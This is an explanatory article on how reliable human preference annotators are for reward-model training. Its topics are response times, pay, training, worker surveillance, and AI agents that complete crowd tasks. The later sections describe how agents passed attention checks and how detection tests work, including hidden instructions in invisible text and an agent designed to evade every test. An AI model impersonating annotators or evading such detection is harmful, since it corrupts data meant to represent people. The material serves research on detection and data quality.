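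Attentive people can also favour an answer because of its position. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) had Prolific participants read or listen to two chatbot answers, one after the other, and rate each from 1 to 100. They rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher, in both text and audio. A difference this small affects which answer wins only when the two are rated closely. It could arise because the second answer is fresher in memory, so it isn't good evidence of carelessness.

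Annotators can also save effort by overusing ties, because choosing "about the same" lets them avoid picking a winner. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7%, and annotators who used more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality. But an annotator with a strict standard for "better" would also use more ties, and those ties would conflict with the consensus whenever it named a winner.

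The ratings collected by Broukhim and colleagues suggest that people who called two answers tied after reading them did so honestly. They had rated the tied answers 3.3 points apart on average, compared with 41.7 points when they named a winner. An annotator who rates one answer 80 and the other 30, then calls them equal, probably isn't paying attention.

If developers discard ties before training, they also do less damage to a reward model than random choices do, because the dataset gets smaller but no noisier. Without a tie button, an indifferent annotator has to pick a side, and the choice enters the data as a preference.

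When annotators rate items instead of choosing between them, the equivalent sign is using the same few scores repeatedly. In the rating part of *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. The annotator at 81% may have been rushing or treating the scale as a yes-or-no question. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the extreme scores went to items that others also rated very high or very low.

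### Learning from response times

Some researchers use response times to improve the reward model, because when a preference is strong, the time can be more informative than the choice. In a drift-diffusion model with a barrier of 1, raising the drift rate v from 2 to 3 raises the chance of choosing the preferred option only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but cuts the average time by about 31%. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear reward functions, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times makes this growth much slower. They assume that all annotators share one reward function, and their main analysis treats the barrier as known.

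Pooling annotators breaks these assumptions if some are more cautious than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing times only within suitable groups, such as comparisons by the same annotator or of texts of similar length. Suppose one annotator made three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. The method trains the reward model to give the quickest choice the largest gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected options, and the slowest choice the smallest. A dummy entry with a gap of zero sits at the bottom of the ranking, so training also pushes the model to score each chosen option above the rejected one. The method uses only the order of the times, so it treats the slowest choice the same whether it took ten seconds or ten minutes.

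On simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data, but it failed with real response times. The real data came from MultiPref, a public dataset in which four annotators from a pool of 227 judged each pair of chatbot answers. The researchers compared several signals of preference strength by training reward models with them and scoring the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

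| Signal of preference strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |
| The annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Response time, compared within annotator and text length | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Training with real response times worked no better than training with random numbers, and both produced a worse reward model than ordinary training. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the way MultiPref recorded time may explain this. The recorded time included the time annotators spent rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justifying their choices, so the choice itself may have taken only a small part of it.

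For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators, which the researchers used as a stand-in for preference strength. The second correlation is negative, as expected if people choose faster when their preference is stronger, but it is too weak to be much use.

When the researchers pooled everyone's times without grouping, accuracy on held-out MultiPref comparisons fell below the result for random order. They suggest that consistently fast annotators may have given poor labels, which the method treated as strong preferences, or that the method may have treated preferences between long texts as weak because those texts took longer to read. The first possibility is especially worrying for crowd work, because the least careful people would have the most influence on the scores.

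### Mixed populations

Even if all annotators are equally careful, differences in their tastes can mislead a reward model trained only on choices. Suppose 70% of annotators slightly prefer A (with strength v = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer B (v = 2), all with a barrier of 1. A gets about 52% of the choices and therefore the higher score, but the average preference favours B because the minority's preference is four times as strong. Response times reveal this difference in strength, since B's supporters choose in about half the time.

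Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turned this idea into an estimator. It weights each choice according to its speed and then averages the weighted choices. They prove that with enough data it recovers the average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice.

On real choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later, the estimator came closer to the participants' average preference than the choice-only estimate did, with a similarity of about 0.998 compared with 0.993 to 0.994 (where 1 is perfect). The improvement is small, and the task involved comparing a few numbers rather than reading text.

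*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) aims to adapt a reward model to types of people who weren't in the training data. It proves that choices alone aren't enough to do this for every type, and that adding response times solves the problem if people decide as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

Echenique and colleagues can apply their estimator without knowing how cautious annotators are, but they assume that all annotators are equally cautious, which they acknowledge is a limitation. A pool that mixes hasty crowd workers with careful ones would violate this assumption. The estimator weights very fast choices roughly in inverse proportion to the time they took, so a choice made in a tenth of the time counts about ten times as much. If the fast clicks are random, they will tend to cancel out but add a lot of noise. If they come from hasty people with real preferences,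 the estimator will give those people's preferences too much weight.

### What a speed cut-off removes

Researchers who use diffusion models in psychology often discard responses faster than a cut-off, typically the time below which accuracy is no better than chance, according to *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained by a diffusion/fast-guess mixture model*. This is reasonable when every item has a right answer, but with preference data researchers usually have to guess the cut-off, and a bad guess can remove the best labels.

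In the drift-diffusion model, discarding fast choices can make an honest annotator's labels less accurate overall. Suppose the annotator has a barrier of 1 and judges equal numbers of clear pairs (v = 2) and close pairs (v = 0.5). Discarding every choice made in under half a unit of time removes 64% of the choices on clear pairs but only 34% of those on close pairs. In this model, fast and slow choices on the same pair are equally likely to match the annotator's true preference, so the cut-off doesn't improve the labels for either kind of pair. But close pairs make up a larger share of the labels that remain, so the percentage that match the true preference falls from 86% to 82%.

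A time cut-off helps only if enough of the fast choices come from people who aren't comparing the options. Even then, a single cut-off will be too strict for some items and too lenient for others. In *Beyond Labels*, the expected time for ranking words rose by 4.4 seconds with each extra word, from about 8.5 seconds for two words to 35 seconds for eight. A ten-second cut-off would reject the average ranking of two words and accept a ranking of eight words that took less than a third of the expected time.

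People also get faster with practice. In Broukhim and colleagues' results, people reading text took about 40% less time on the last of 20 comparisons than on the first. A fixed time cut-off would therefore remove more of an annotator's later work. The researchers attribute the change to efficiency rather than declining effort, because the ratings stayed stable. That evidence is limited, since they tested whether average ratings drifted up or down, and ratings can become more random without their average changing.

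A minimum response time does not filter out slow guesses, like those of the MTurk workers judging moving dots, or people who leave the page open while doing something else. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which had annotators compare pieces of music, removed eight of 8,054 listening times that were longer than 500 seconds and probably came from idle pages. The remaining times had a median of 13.5 seconds and a mean of 22.8. When times are this skewed, a few distracted people can raise the mean of a whole pool, so medians are safer for comparing online annotators with students in a lab.

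Ballard and colleagues' mixture model estimates how often each person guessed, so it needs no cut-off and discards no one for failing an attention check. But it needs known right answers, which only gold items have in preference data. If annotators who answer in under ten seconds do no better than chance on gold items, there is a good case for discarding equally fast answers to ordinary items of similar length. If they still get the gold items right, a ten-second cut-off is too high, at least for easy pairs.

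## Do pay, training and monitoring make online annotators more engaged?

In a lab, the experimenter explains the task, lets people practise, corrects their mistakes, watches them work and sometimes threatens to withhold the fee if they don't try. Researchers can do versions of all this online. It would help to know which parts make annotators more engaged, because a worked example costs almost nothing per annotator, while recording everything a worker does is expensive and intrusive.

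### Paying more and paying for quality

The comparison between the two gesture studies can't show whether higher pay makes workers more careful, because the better-paid workers also faced easier checks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, weren't testing pay, but they paid Prolific workers two different fees for the same task, comparing clips from the driving game that Knox and colleagues had used. They aimed to pay $15 an hour. In one experiment, they paid everyone $7.50, but the control group skipped a long training session and finished in about half the time, so its members earned roughly $30 an hour. In a later experiment, they gave a new control group the same instructions and paid them $3.75.

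The researchers removed people who failed a quiz on the rules or preferred a clip in which the car hits a sheep. They removed 9 of the 19 people paid the higher fee and 11 of the 20 paid half as much. Doubling the fee made little visible difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a sizeable effect, and the researchers didn't assign people to the two fees at random.

A flat fee gives people a reason to accept a task but not to do it well. A quality bonus gives them a reason to do it well, but only if the check that decides the bonus distinguishes careful work from careless work. Suppose a worker makes 50 comparisons, and careful reading takes a minute longer per comparison than skimming. At $15 an hour, the extra 50 minutes are worth $12.50. If the bonus requires correct answers on three out of four gold items, a careful worker who gets 95% of such items right will earn it 98.6%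 of the time, and a skimmer who gets 80% right will earn it 82% of the time. Careful reading adds only about 17 percentage points to the chance of a bonus, so the bonus would have to be about $75 to make up for the lost time. If the check requires eight correct answers out of ten, about $40 is enough.

Both sums are far more than most crowd studies pay for a whole task. A bonus for passing an easy check therefore mainly discourages people from clicking at random, and it doesn't always do that. In *Real-World Summarization*, only 24% of workers passed a check that carried a bonus. The prospect of losing future work may be a stronger incentive, since that work can be worth more than any single bonus.

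### Training people to pass a check

In Oppenheimer and colleagues' study, people who had to repeat a hidden-instruction check until they passed it later gave good answers, though the repetition may not have been the reason. In *Can we turn shirkers into workers?*, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2016) tried several ways of getting inattentive survey respondents to pay attention, including training. More people then passed the checks, but their answers to the other questions were no less noisy, and some respondents dropped out.

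One likely explanation is that people learned to recognise the checks, which doesn't help them with the rest of the survey. If so, training annotators this way raises the pass rate but makes the check less informative. Training should be more likely to improve the labels if people practise the judgement itself.

### Worked examples and practice

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a platform for collecting human feedback and recruited about 100 crowd workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning research. The workers compared clips of simulated robots, self-driving cars and Atari games, following detailed instructions. For a walking robot, for example, the better clip was usually the one in which the robot travelled farther, but not if it was slipping, walking on one leg or about to fall. For each task, the researchers also labelled five examples and explained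 their reasoning.

To test these measures, the researchers labelled 300 clips from a task in which a car turns left, and had five workers label 100 clips under each of three conditions. In the first, workers saw only the task description. In the second, they also saw the five examples. The third added a filter that discarded labels when accuracy on a small set of expert-labelled items fell below a threshold. The workers' agreement with the researchers improved at each step and reached 98%.

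The improvement from examples is good evidence that some errors came from misunderstanding, because an explanation would do little for someone who wasn't paying attention. The last step is harder to interpret, because a filter that removes labels for disagreeing with experts will raise agreement with experts even if no one becomes more careful. The test also covered only one task and five workers. The 98% measures how well people applied the researchers' standard, as Yuan and colleagues intended, rather than the workers' own preferences.

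Before judging Atari clips, workers also had to play the game for at least ten minutes. This is a sensible way to teach people what a good move looks like, and it doesn't exclude those who are new to the game, as a familiarity quiz would. But Yuan and colleagues didn't compare these workers with others who hadn't played, so the benefit is unknown.

Yuan and colleagues did compare the crowd's labels with labels that a script generated from the game's score. Systems trained on the crowd's labels scored higher in all five Atari games, but in three of them the difference was tiny. The largest relative gap was in Breakout, where the average score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones. Yuan and colleagues treat the scripted labels as a kind of expert judgement, but a script that adds up points in a short clip can underrate a good position that hasn't yet produced points. The result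 shows that labels from trained crowd workers can be more useful than labels based on short-term scores, but not that crowd workers match human experts.

### Teaching annotators the algorithm's rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people for a different purpose, which was to get them to choose in the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. An algorithm that learns from choices has to assume something about how people make them, and if the assumption is wrong, the algorithm can learn the wrong preferences even from careful choices. Researchers usually respond to this problem by looking for a more realistic assumption.

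They used two rules for comparing clips of the driving game. Partial return is the score within the clip, and regret is the number of points the driver has given up compared with the best possible play. Suppose each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50, and two vans start six moves away. Van A picks up one coin in three moves but ends up seven moves from the destination. Van B drives three moves straight towards it. Van A has the higher score so far, −2 against −3. But the best final score A can still reach is 41, compared with 44 for B, so A has a regret of 3 and B has none. Someone judging by partial return prefers A, and someone judging by regret prefers B.

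The researchers tried three ways of influencing people. In the first experiment, they showed either the score or the regret beside each clip, without telling people to use it. This isn't practical for real data collection, because a developer who could calculate these numbers wouldn't need human preferences.

In the second experiment, the researchers taught participants one of the rules. Participants learned to calculate the relevant quantity and practised on three clips with feedback. They then compared six pairs in their own way, read a worked example, compared six more pairs with feedback, learned which mistakes to avoid, and compared another six with feedback. After this training, they made the 50 comparisons that counted. In a follow-up, the researchers taught the rule in the driving game but collected the choices in a space game with a different look and different scoring.

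The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule.

| Method | Rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
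| Numbers displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in another game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training in another game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers and training people both had large effects on how closely people followed the score. The effects on regret were smaller outside the first experiment, partly because untrained people already tended to choose by regret. Rewording the question moved people about ten points towards the score and had no significant effect on regret. In a follow-up where tunnels sent the van to random places, neither of two reworded questions had a significant effect in the intended direction.

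The first experiment kept data from 39 to 43 MTurk workers per group. The other experiments had only nine or ten people per group, each making 50 choices, so one or two unusual people could noticeably change a result.

The training experiment also changed the question participants answered. It asked trained participants "which path has the highest score so far?", or the equivalent for regret, instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The new question is closer to an arithmetic problem than a preference, so some of the effect attributed to training may come from the question. The reworded questions in the third experiment were vaguer, so their weaker effect doesn't show how much a direct instruction would achieve without training.

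Training can also tire people. In the space game, those who had learned regret rated the difficulty of concentrating at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned the simpler rule. They were also less confident that they could work out the answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning two games and a demanding calculation was too much, which could explain why the training didn't carry over. But 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, and there was less room for improvement because the control group already followed regret 72.9% of the time.

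### Reliability or obedience?

These percentages measure how often people followed a rule, not reliability in the usual sense, which is whether they would make the same choice again or agree with one another. Following a shared rule does tend to raise agreement, but a bad rule would raise it just as much if people followed it as often. If two people each match the score rule 53.7% of the time and their departures from it are independent, they will agree on about 50% of two-way choices. At 75.5%, they will agree on about 63%.

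Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that training changed how people chose, in the direction the researchers wanted, and did not simply teach them the game better. Better understanding should have made choices fit both rules more closely, but the choices of people who had learned the score rule fitted the regret rule less well than the control group's did.

People who had learned the score rule rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), compared with 6.3 for those who had learned the regret rule. For many of their labels, people in the score group therefore probably followed the instruction rather than choosing what they thought was better.

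Labels that fit the rule better didn't always produce better reward functions. Reward functions learned from people trained in regret more often produced near-perfect driving, but training people in the score rule in the same game made the results worse. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of comparisons in which one clip ends early, which the score-based method needs to learn the value of reaching the destination. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results. In the space game, regret training improved the learned reward functions even though it hadn't made people's choices fit the rule more closely.

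Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are trying to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That distinction is clear in a game where the researchers have taught everyone the same goal, but less clear for chatbot answers, where a rule such as "prefer the more cautious answer" tells annotators what to value. Such training is reasonable if annotators stand in for the developers, but it defeats the purpose if they are meant to represent the public. The choice of rule also matters less for chatbots, because the differences between the rules mostly disappear when people compare single answers rather than long sequences of actions.

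The screening results are the best hint that training affected engagement or understanding. The researchers removed only 1 of 11 people trained in regret, compared with 9 of 19 in the control group and 9 of 19 trained in the score rule. Working out the best possible finish may have forced people to learn the game properly, but with so few people, the difference could also be luck.

### Who pays for training and feedback?

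If the lower failure rate is real, training would add only about 16% to the cost of each usable annotator, even though it doubles the length of the session. At $15 an hour, an untrained participant costs $3.75 and a trained one $7.50. Getting ten usable people took 19 recruits in the control group and 11 in the regret group, which comes to $71.25 and $82.50 if everyone is paid for their time. The increase would be smaller if the annotators stayed for more than 50 comparisons.

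Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues included training time in the fee. On a platform that pays only for completed tasks, the same training would halve a worker's hourly earnings for the session, and a worker who then failed the final check might earn nothing. Unpaid training would also favour people who can afford to work for free, and could change who supplies the preferences.

Feedback also has a drawback for researchers, because explaining exactly why someone failed a check can reveal how to pass it next time. But annotators can't use feedback to improve if they don't know how researchers judge their work, and a penalty they don't understand is a poor incentive. Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by explaining practice items in full and keeping the gold items secret.

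### Watching workers through software

Limited but plausible evidence suggests that people are more diligent when observed. In Uittenhove and colleagues' memory task, observation made a clear difference only to whether people followed one tedious instruction, which a microphone could check.

Commercial platforms can monitor workers much more. On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Scale AI, whose Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers doing tasks such as writing prompts and ranking answers. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data and requiring an invasive biometric check before people can earn money.

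Reuters, which saw the complaints, described allegations that up to 19 trackers run while people work and that some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Workers also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, an identity verification company, and the complaints say these checks recur without explanation. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) also reports an allegation that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while freelancers worked.

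Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, citing Reuters). As of 3 November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

Scale AI can point out that people choose to join the platform and can read its terms, but noyb replies that they must agree to the biometric check to get paid. noyb also argues that platforms wrongly classify workers as self-employed, which often excludes them from social benefits and affects their wages. It wants regulators to fine Scale AI and examine how Outlier assigns tasks. The complaints also accuse the company of not answering workers' requests for their own data, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

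A company that buys labels from strangers has reasons to check on them. Identity checks can make it harder to sell an account or run several at once, and a session replay could show that a worker pasted in an explanation or chose before scrolling to the second answer. But keystrokes and mouse movements are weak evidence of reading. De Langis and colleagues could link the pointer to particular words only because they blurred the rest of the text. Workers who know their mouse is being recorded can also keep moving it without reading. Advertising trackers have no obvious use in judging label quality.

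The complaints are about whether the tracking is legal, so they can't show whether it makes annotators more careful. Researchers could test that fairly simply by randomly assigning some annotators to ordinary work and others to a version that records only whether they scroll through both answers. They would tell the second group about the recording, then compare how often each group notices a serious mistake in the last paragraph of an answer. If the recorded group noticed more mistakes, developers would get some of the benefit of a supervisor without recording anyone's face or keystrokes.

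## Can AI agents pass the checks, and does meeting people in person solve the problem?

Someone paid to compare chatbot answers can now hand the work to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to read web pages and click on them. Ordinary attention checks do little to detect these agents. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) point out in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* that researchers designed the checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding, whereas language models can reliably follow complex instructions.

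Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to demonstrate the problem. He gave it general instructions of about 500 words and, for each survey, an invented person to impersonate, with details such as age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Its answers were also consistent with one another. When impersonating an 88-year-old grandmother, for example, it reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events, because hers were grown up.

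Strict checks can increase the proportion of agents among participants. Suppose that 10 of 100 applicants are agents, the rest are careful people who get 95% of gold items right, and researchers admit only those who get four out of four. About 81% of the people would pass, and nearly all the agents would if they did as well as Westwood's. Agents would then make up about 12% of those admitted, compared with 10% of applicants.

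However, it is easier for an agent to pass one survey's checks than to stay on a platform undetected. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Prolific and CloudResearch follow each account over time and look for unusual patterns across many studies, and that Westwood never tested his agent against this monitoring. One of these authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is fair. Westwood's experiment shows that an agent can look like a careful respondent, but it doesn't measure how many respondents are agents.

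### Twelve tests on seven platforms

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how common agents are. They put 12 detection tests into one survey, including an ordinary attention check, a question about AI use, and tasks involving sound or pictures. Some tests were reverse shibboleths, which are questions that an AI can answer but most people can't, so a right answer is suspicious. Others hid an instruction in transparent text that only software would read. They also recorded how respondents typed and moved a slider, and used reCAPTCHA, a common bot detector.

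They then gave the survey to 211 people in person as a baseline, and more than 16% of these people failed some of the tests. Even on a platform with no agents, such a test would flag about one respondent in six, and researchers could easily mistake those people for bots.

The researchers also ran the survey with three commercial agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus), first with simple instructions and then with an extended version of Westwood's. Independent experts built six more agents without seeing the survey, and another expert built one with full knowledge of the tests.

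Five tests separated people from agents well: the typing measure, a multi-part reverse shibboleth, two hidden instructions and reCAPTCHA. Fewer than 2% of the people failed each one, compared with more than 40% of the commercial agents given simple instructions. The attention check and the tasks with sound or pictures were not among the five.

Anders and colleagues had suggested catching agents with an altered optical illusion. The usual version shows two equal circles that look different in size, but in the altered version the sizes really are different. Agents apparently recognised the illusion and called the circles equal. A test like this works only until models get better at seeing. Zhang and colleagues note that their five tests assume only that AI does the task differently from people, not that it is worse at anything. That assumption seems safer to rely on, although it may not last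 either.

They counted anyone who failed at least one of the five tests as a possible AI.

| Where respondents came from | People | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
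| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The tests caught every commercial agent that worked without human help, and all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. When a person helped Atlas, the tests caught only about two thirds of its runs, though a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure.

Prolific's 6.0% is 12 people, compared with 5 in person, and the difference was not statistically significant. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in their commentary *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, take the results as evidence of significant penetration by bots on all the platforms, but for Prolific that claim goes beyond the data.

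The higher failure rates also don't directly measure how many respondents were agents. If the tests caught every agent and 2.4% of people, a 41% failure rate would mean that about 40% of the MTurk respondents were agents. But people can look up answers and paste in text more easily at home than in front of a research assistant, so some of those who failed were probably people doing things like this.

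The flagged respondents changed the results, whether or not they were AI agents. The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and those who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The MTurk average was 2.33, far above the 0.86 of the people surveyed in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. This question probably shows the problem at its worst, because people who let an AI take surveys for them have an obvious reason to approve of it. The shift might be much smaller on an unrelated question, such as one about shampoo.

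The tests never caught the agent built with full knowledge of them, excluding reCAPTCHA, which its designer didn't try to get past. The agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that many such agents went unnoticed.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby find this less reassuring because the cost of running AI agents has been falling fast. If it halved three times, the agent would make a profit. Annotation can also pay better than surveys. At the $15 an hour that Jung and colleagues paid, 8.2 minutes of work earns $2.05, so the cost would only need to halve twice.

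Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests so that nobody can prepare for them. Tchernichovski and Jacoby reply that scientists have to publish their methods, and that operators can learn from every published test which behaviour to suppress. This is less of a problem for a company collecting preference data, because it can keep its tests secret.

### Language models or older bots?

A study led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, found much lower rates. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a detector built by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. In an earlier test, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. With samples of that size, its error rate could still be about 2%, which is higher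 than the rate it found at the 12 companies.

The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed little comprehension, while the chatbots that Gordon's team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that most of the flagged respondents were probably old-fashioned scripted bots, which fill in forms without understanding them. If he is right, ordinary attention checks would still remove many of them. Westwood declined to join the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial interest in the result and said nobody outside the company could check the claims because it hadn't released the detector.

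The gap between 16% and 41% on MTurk isn't surprising, because the two studies used different tests and Gordon's participants had high approval ratings. Both found MTurk much worse than the other platforms, which fits the poor consistency that Shimoni and Axelrod measured there in 2024. That finding is now historical because MTurk has closed. It stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) gives 30 September as its closing date. Developers can also no longer hire MTurk workers to label data through two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI.

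### Suspicious response times

Some response times collected online may be faked, although they might seem harder to fake than opinions. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) examined 39 Prolific participants in a task where people respond to a target after a cue. Human response times usually include a tail of slow responses, vary more in conditions where people are slower, and depend partly on the previous response. Several participants' response times lacked one or more of these features and looked more like data the researchers had simulated. The researchers called for routine screening of all online response-time data, including data already published.

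This is weak evidence of bots. The unusual features didn't always occur in the same people, and real people vary. If 5% of humans looked odd on each of the three measures, and the measures were independent, five or six out of 39 humans would look odd on at least one.

Westwood and Frederick replied with what they considered empirical evidence that AI contamination is real and substantial. Zhang and colleagues describe this evidence as an audit of one platform based on typing speed and pasting. Rothschild and colleagues object that the reply didn't include the survey, the sampling method or the analysis, so readers can't tell what the reported rate means. They also see no sign that Westwood and Frederick first used known methods of discouraging AI use, and they suspect that the rate is higher than a typical researcher would find.

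A second reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalyses the original data and compares them with offline data from a similar task. It concludes that unusual response times don't imply bots, and that building a bot for one such task wouldn't be worth the money. The offline data serve as a baseline, as Zhang and colleagues' in-person sample does. Preference data would need its own baseline, because the time people take to compare two chatbot answers depends heavily on the length of the answers.

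### People who get help from AI

An annotator can use AI for just part of the job, for example by pasting two answers into a chatbot, asking which is better, and clicking on whatever it recommends. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use AI for only part of an answer, which seems much more common than full delegation.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke data from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures to deter them. These participants did up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others on the tasks, but answered questionnaires less consistently. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which may mean that some were working for someone else.

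Other estimates are higher. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, cite a crowd-work study in which up to 24% of people used a language model after being asked not to. In their own pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but this figure is hard to interpret because people also copy and paste for innocent reasons. In a survey described by Zulkey (2024), about a third of online survey takers said they had used tools such as ChatGPT to answer questions. These figures are consistent with the low rates of agents on Prolific, because a verified human can still ask a chatbot for help.

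Some contractors who train commercial chatbots also use AI to do their work. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two investigations of OpenAI's contractors. The first, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), describes a project in which contractors read a real user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and critique several possible responses. The second, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published eight days later, reports that companies had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI in their work.

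Cox spoke to three such contractors, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened all the time and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits people for AI training. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. These accounts are anonymous and include no rate, but they show that hiring through a vendor doesn't solve the problem.

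An internal document bars reviewers of contractors' work from using AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must not tell contractors why they are under suspicion. All of these signs except speed depend on the written text, so they would miss a contractor who wrote a critique in their own words but asked a chatbot which response to prefer.

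A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst response on purpose. Tests for AI would not catch this person, who is human and may be reading carefully, but gold items could, because someone who always picks the worse answer will fail nearly all of them.

### How much of this carries over to preference labels?

Most of these detection methods need typed text, but a preference label is usually a click. On MTurk, the typing test flagged 37 of the 41 people who failed at least one test. The published totals don't show how many of those 37 the other four tests would have caught, so they don't establish how well the tests would work in a task without typing.

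Some of the methods carry over. A platform can run reCAPTCHA on any page, and one of the hidden instructions that worked in the survey tested a choice rather than typed text. Researchers can also occasionally ask for a written reason, as Community Alignment did, but this only shows who wrote the reason.

In 2025, Prolific introduced a check for open-ended answers that detects behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs. According to the company's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, a newer check covers every question and was 100% accurate in internal tests. But it looks for non-human behaviour, so it could miss an annotator who asks a chatbot on their phone and then clicks the answer by hand.

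The usual measures of reliability don't detect agents either. An agent that passes every gold item and gives the same answer to repeated items will look like an excellent annotator. Agents based on similar models will also tend to agree with each other. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, so that two of them agree 52% of the time. If agents that always choose A replace a fifth of the people, A's share rises to 68% and agreement rises to about 56%. A developer could easily mistake the higher agreement for an improvement in the annotators.

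Whether it matters that an AI agent produced the labels depends on what they are for. If annotators stand in for the developers, a good model's choice may be as useful as a tired contractor's, although the developers could have got it more cheaply by running the model themselves. If annotators are supposed to represent the public, the agent's label is worthless even when it looks sensible. Tchernichovski and Jacoby make the same point about market research, where an agent can write fluently about a shampoo it has never used.

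### What presence in a room guarantees

An experimenter who is in the room and can see the screen can confirm that a person made each choice without consulting a chatbot. No available online method gives the same assurance. An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who is using it today. Rilla and colleagues say that live Zoom sessions, in which people answer aloud, offer the strongest verification of the online methods they discuss. But a camera pointed at someone's face doesn't show what else is on their screen, and a microphone like the one in Uittenhove and colleagues' lab wouldn't detect someone silently glancing at a phone.

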